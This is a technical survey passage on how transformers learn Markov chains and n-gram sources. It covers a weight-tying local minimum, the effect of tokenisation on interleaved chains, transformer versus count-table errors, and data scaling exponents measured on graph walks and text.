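The one-layer transformer in the opening section always predicted the stationary frequencies of its chain, which switched from a to b with probability p = 0.5 and from b to a with probability q = 0.8. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the loss has a local minimum at this prediction when p + q > 1 and the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens (weight tying). The excess loss at this minimum is the mutual information between neighbouring tokens, here 0.047 nats. The theorem concerns the expected loss, so more data would not remove the minimum.

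The condition on p + q arises because small weights in a weight-tied model make repetition more likely. The current token's vector passes straight through to the output, where its dot product with itself raises the token's own logit. But if p + q > 1, b is less likely after b than after a, so a small step away from zero weights makes the predictions worse.

With separate input and output vectors, the same point is only a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions, and the trained models escaped it. Models with two or more layers also plateaued at this loss before dropping to the optimum. *Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outcome for one-layer models also depends on the initial weights. It characterises when training reaches each kind of minimum and gives guidelines for choosing initial weights.

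The second-order chain made of two interleaved copies is harder to learn. Even with p + q < 1, transformers with full attention predicted the stationary frequencies at every depth tried, with or without weight tying. A one-layer model learned the chain when its attention was limited to about the last 50 tokens, but failed when the limit was 100. Deeper models needed shorter windows.

A model can predict a first-order chain without attention, because the current token's vector reaches the output directly. In the second-order chain, attention has to pick out the token two places back. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole window, so this token's share of the average shrinks as the window grows. This is probably why short windows help.

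The losses below follow from p and q and the distribution each model learned.

| Source | Model | Loss reached, in nats | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, p = 0.2, q = 0.3 | one layer, tied | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| First order, p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | one layer, tied | 0.666 | 0.619 |
| First order, p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | one layer, untied | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Second order, p = 0.2, q = 0.3 | any depth, full attention | 0.673 | 0.545 |
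| Second order, p = 0.2, q = 0.3 | one layer, attention to about 50 tokens | 0.545 | 0.545 |

When B = 10, an excess training loss of 0.047 nats adds about 2 nats to the in-sample bound on the KL error for finite classes, however many tokens the model is trained on.

### Changing the tokens

Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, found the same failure on the interleaved chain with p = q = 0.8. The loss stayed near 0.693 nats, above the entropy of 0.500, when they varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width. They then applied byte-pair encoding, which builds a dictionary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. With a dictionary of only ten tokens, models with up to 70 times fewer parameters reached a loss close to the entropy.

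Like the models trained on raw symbols, the tokenised models predicted nearly the same distribution over tokens at almost every position, so they had not learned to use context. But each token covers several symbols, so its frequency already reflects the dependence among them.

Cutting a first-order sequence into blocks of r symbols shows the effect. A model that knows the frequency of each block but ignores the previous block lacks context only for the first symbol of each block. Its loss per symbol is therefore

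H + (H₀ − H)/r,

where H is the entropy given the previous symbol and H₀ is the entropy of the stationary distribution. For p = q = 0.8, this falls from 0.693 nats at r = 1 to 0.597 at r = 2 and 0.520 at r = 10. Blocks of ten symbols require a dictionary of 1,024 tokens.

A learned dictionary can be much smaller because it contains only frequent strings. If every transition has probability at least δ, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that some tokeniser with d tokens brings the loss of such a context-free model down to

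H/(1 − ε), with ε = log(1/δ)/(0.99 log d).

A learner can build this tokeniser from about d symbols, up to logarithmic factors. For a chain that switches with probability 0.001, it needs a dictionary of about 1.15 million tokens to reach a loss of twice the entropy. With blocks of equal length, each block would need 87 symbols and the dictionary would need about 10²⁶ tokens. A version of byte-pair encoding that is easier to analyse has a guarantee weaker by roughly a factor of two, and it needs about d² symbols.

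Tokenisation avoids an optimisation problem, but it is still a statistically inefficient way to learn a chain. From a million symbols, a first-order count table would have an error of about 10⁻⁶ nats, whereas the tokenised model's loss may exceed the entropy by 0.008 nats. A transformer that also learned the dependence between tokens could do better than the theorem guarantees.

### Transformers against counts

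The failure on interleaved chains does not extend to all higher-order chains. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with between 500,000 and 4 million weights on fixed chains whose rows were independent random draws. Each chain produced 50,000 training strings with an average length of 40, so n is about two million. For comparison, the paper reports the best result from count tables with several kinds of smoothing.

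Each prediction in the table is the previous section's formula for the error of a count table, Vᵏ(V − 1)/(2n), multiplied by 40. We multiply by 40 because Svete and colleagues report the KL error of whole strings, assumed here to be in nats.

| Order k | V | Predicted for counting | Measured, counting | Measured, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.04 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
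| 3 | 16 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 27 | 17.3 | 78.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 157 | 50.4 | 86.4 |

The negative value is noise from estimating the error on test strings. Counting comes close to the prediction when each context occurs often enough. For k = 5 and V = 16, each context occurs only about twice, and the formula's prediction is far too high. The transformers were close to optimal only in the smallest case. For k = 5 and V = 8, counting nearly learned the chain, so the data were sufficient, but the transformer's error was more than 20 times as large.

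Short training is a likely cause of the transformers' errors. Ten passes over the data in batches of 128 strings take at most 3,900 gradient steps. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) found that longer training helps greatly when a model has to estimate a random chain from the prompt. With one head per layer, two-layer models learned chains up to order 4 and three-layer models up to order 8. In earlier experiments by Edelman and colleagues, single-head models of this kind had not got beyond first-order statistics. Nobody has shown that longer training closes the gap for a fixed chain, but these results make it unsafe to assume that the transformers' errors reflect a limit of the architecture.

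The transformers did better when the chain's probabilities came from shared parameters. In one family of sources, random vectors represent the tokens, and a random rank-16 matrix maps the vectors of the last k tokens to logits.

| Order k | V | Counting | Transformer | Feed-forward network on the last k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 64 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
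| 7 | 256 | 67.6 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| 11 | 64 | 58.2 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| 11 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

For long contexts, sharing gives the transformer a clear advantage over counting, as the theory of restricted classes predicts. The feed-forward network does even better, probably because its window is fixed and so it doesn't have to learn which positions matter.

Part of the improvement over unshared chains arises because the chains with shared parameters are easier for every method. Counting can't exploit the sharing, but it also improves greatly, from 50.4 to 3.1 for k = 5 and V = 16. The way Svete and colleagues draw the shared parameters gives logits with a standard deviation of about 36 at k = 5 and rank 16, so one token usually has almost all the probability and the strings visit few contexts.

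Svete and colleagues also tested sources with the linear-logit form analysed earlier. With k = 3 and V = 64, such a source has about 12,000 free parameters, which suggests an error of 0.1 per string. A linear-logit model trained on the data had an error of 40, while the transformer's error on the same source was only 0.6. The linear model's loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima. The optimiser settings must therefore have kept the model far from its minimum. A training run can fail to reach the error in the bound even with a convex loss and enough data.

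### Rates measured on known chains

Svete and colleagues did not vary the number of training strings, so their results give no rate. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, did vary the number of tokens. Their simplest sources are random walks on graphs, which are first-order chains. The nodes are the tokens, and each step moves to a neighbouring node, in the basic version with equal probability for each neighbour. They trained two-layer transformers and fitted the test loss for each network size by

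E + B·n^(−r).

Here E is the loss the network would approach with unlimited data, and r is the data exponent. For each setting, they tried 14 learning rates and three random initialisations and kept the best result.

Once every transition has occurred many times, the error from counting is half the number of free probabilities divided by n, so r is 1. For a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, the error is about 49,000/n, or 0.0005 nats at 100 million tokens.

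| Source | Data exponent r | Tokens needed to cut the excess loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, any fixed chain | 1 | 10 times as many |
| Walk on 1,000 nodes | 0.68 | 29 times |
| Walk on 8,192 nodes | 0.75 | 22 times |
| Chain with the word-pair statistics of web text | 0.55 | 67 times |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | about 140 times |
| Web text, four training set-ups | 0.36–0.55 | 66–580 times |

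The trained networks therefore learned these chains more slowly than counting would in the long run. One reason may be that each network saw every token only once, in batches of 100 sequences, so training on fewer tokens also meant taking fewer gradient steps. The exponent therefore depends on both optimisation and estimation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that several passes over the data might raise the exponent.

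Optimisation can itself produce a power law. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies a linear first-order model when token frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The number of gradient steps must then grow with the vocabulary size V, because gradient descent learns each token's row at a speed roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Tokens beyond rank i make up a share log(V/i)/log V of the text. To reduce the unlearned share to 10% with V = 50,000, gradient descent has to learn the rows down to rank 17,000, where the token is 17,000 times rarer than the most common one. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, scales better with V on such data.

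Barkeshli and colleagues emphasise that power laws appeared even on graphs with no power law in their structure. Counting already gives a power law in n with exponent 1, so the low exponents need a special explanation, but the existence of a power law doesn't. The fitted values should be read with some caution because they changed with the range of data used for the fit. Power laws also fitted far better than exponentials, but that doesn't rule out a curve that slowly bends towards 1/n. On a larger graph with two million edges, the exponent was 1.36 with equal probabilities and 0.85 with unequal ones. An exponent above 1 can't persist for general unknown probabilities, but it could if the learner discovers that all neighbours are equally likely, because it then only has to find the edges.

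### Why a finite chain cannot stay slow

A chain with a fixed vocabulary and order has a fixed number of free probabilities. Once every possible transition has occurred many times, new data only refine the estimates of these probabilities, and the error of a good estimator falls like 1/n. The error can fall more slowly only before that point, while new transitions are still appearing in the data.

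This period is long for language. Barkeshli and colleagues' word-pair chain has 50,257 tokens and about 33 million possible transitions, after they removed pairs that occurred five times or fewer. Its eventual counting error is about 16 million/n. With 100 million training tokens, a transition occurs three times on average, and most occur less often because a few are very frequent. If the number of distinct transitions seen in the data grows like n^(1−r), dividing it by n gives an error of order n^(−r). An exponent of 0.55 is therefore plausible over the range of the experiment, but the number of transitions is finite, so the error must eventually fall faster.

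The same is true if the chain has a long memory. In an order-k chain, the entropy of the next token given the last m tokens stops falling at m = k. If dependence weakens gradually with distance, a learner may learn to use one earlier position after another, and its loss may fall slowly for some time. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), Yüksel and others showed in 2025 that models learn such chains sequentially. Once the learner uses all k positions, only the estimation error remains.

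### Text: longer contexts as the data grow

In text, there may be no distance beyond which earlier tokens stop helping to predict the next one. Cagnetta and colleagues use this to derive a data exponent from two measurable properties of a text collection. The correlation between tokens m places apart falls like m^(−c), measured by the largest singular value of the matrix of covariances between all pairs of tokens. The entropy of the next token given the last m tokens approaches its limit like m^(−g).

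The argument has three steps:

1. Estimating a covariance from n tokens leaves random noise of order 1/√n. Dependence at distance m is therefore visible only if m^(−c) is above this level, so the longest usable context grows like n^(1/(2c)).
2. Suppose that the model quickly learns to predict well from everything within that distance. The remaining excess loss is then mainly the entropy that a longer context would remove, which is proportional to m^(−g).
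3. Substituting the usable context for m gives an excess loss of order n^(−g/(2c)).

| Text | Entropy exponent g | Correlation exponent c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the excess loss by 20%. This fits Kavian and colleagues' experiments, where longer windows lowered the test loss on the same dataset.

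Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of text from two collections. On both, the learning curves had about the predicted slope. They also measured the loss separately for each context length m, and the curves for different lengths nearly coincided after they rescaled the amount of data by m^(2c) and the loss by m^(−g). This is stronger evidence than the overall slope, which could have many explanations. The test isn't fully independent, since g comes from the losses of the models trained on the most data, but several architectures gave consistent values of g.

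For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall curve did, as the contrast with a finite chain suggests. At a fixed context length, the model only has to improve its estimates, whereas the overall curve is slow because of contexts that have just become usable.

### Comparing the exponents

The values of 0.185 and 0.141 are much lower than the 0.36–0.55 that Barkeshli and colleagues found for web text. Much of the difference may come from how the two groups treated the unavoidable loss. Cagnetta and colleagues effectively set it to zero, because their rescaling of the loss curves includes no limiting entropy. If the loss is E + B·n^(−r), where E is the unavoidable loss, its slope on logarithmic axes has magnitude r times the share of the loss that exceeds E. When that share is one third, a true exponent of 0.5 appears as 0.17.

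Leaving out the limit lowers g and the measured data exponent by the same factor, so the relation between text statistics and learning curves can still hold. But it makes 0.185 an unreliable rate for the KL error. Nobody knows the entropy of text, and a fitted E is an extrapolation. For six Pythia models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that including such a constant nearly doubled the exponent for model size.

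They also refitted the results of the 2022 Chinchilla experiments, which varied both model size and training tokens. Fitting each model size separately gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. A single formula for all sizes gave a data term of 2,144/n^0.367. For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 140 billion tokens (20 per weight), this term is 0.17 nats. The compression bound of Finzi and colleagues limits the gap to about 1.8 nats at the same ratio of tokens to weights. The term and the gap don't measure exactly the same thing, but the comparison suggests that the best available bounds are about ten times too large at this scale.

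Many of the capacity bounds fall like 1/√n, an exponent of one half, which is close to several of the measured exponents. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because each bound is an upper limit for every source that meets its conditions, while the measured exponent changes with the source. Measured exponents below one half don't contradict the bounds either. If a network of fixed size reaches its lowest training loss, its excess loss over the best available weights must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/√n, but the bounds become small enough to be informative only at thousands of tokens per weight, far beyond these experiments. For text, a power law slower than 1/√n can therefore hold for a fixed network until n is very large compared with the number of weights, and can continue past that point only if the network grows with the data.

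Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation doesn't replace these bounds, because its second step assumes that the model learns quickly within the usable context. They expect this assumption to fail for count tables and shallow networks. The question of why deep networks satisfy it is close to the one sample-complexity theory is meant to answer. Convolutional networks also do better than the argument predicts on some artificial hierarchical languages, so the visibility of pairwise correlations is not a strict limit. In the experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The predictions have not been tested on models that train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

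A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in an artificial task with a small set of answers. Most tokens started at the loss expected from guessing and improved within a short interval, at very different times, while the average loss declined smoothly. The shape of the total curve therefore reveals little about how a model learns, and it is more useful to measure loss at separate context lengths or on separate tokens.

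### How far count rules describe a trained model

If a transformer learns text by using gradually longer contexts, its predictions should resemble those of count tables with gradually longer contexts. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested this on a model with 160 million weights that made four passes over the 480 million tokens of TinyStories. Each of the study's 378 rules uses up to seven recent tokens. A rule can keep a token, ignore it, or treat its position as a wildcard that any token may fill. It then predicts the next token from the counts of what followed matching contexts in the training data.

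For each context, Nguyen chose the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. The rule and the transformer had the same most likely token in 79% of cases, and in 68% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Early in training, rules with short contexts described the model best, and rules with longer contexts gradually replaced them. This agrees with the account of growing usable context, although here the number of training steps changed rather than the size of the training set.

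The percentages overstate how well counting explains the model. Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and with hundreds of candidates some will match it by chance. He calls the result a description rather than an explanation because it does not predict which rule will apply. The KL divergence between the two distributions can also be large even when they agree on the most likely token.

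The rules matched the transformer's predictions most closely where five training runs with differently shuffled data gave similar predictions. These cases included very common contexts, for which the log loss pushes the model towards the observed frequencies. Predictions were also stable for some rare contexts, where a rule with a shorter context often fitted well. The transformer thus behaves somewhat like a smoothed count table that falls back on shorter contexts when data are scarce, but the rules do not show how it chooses which tokens to ignore.
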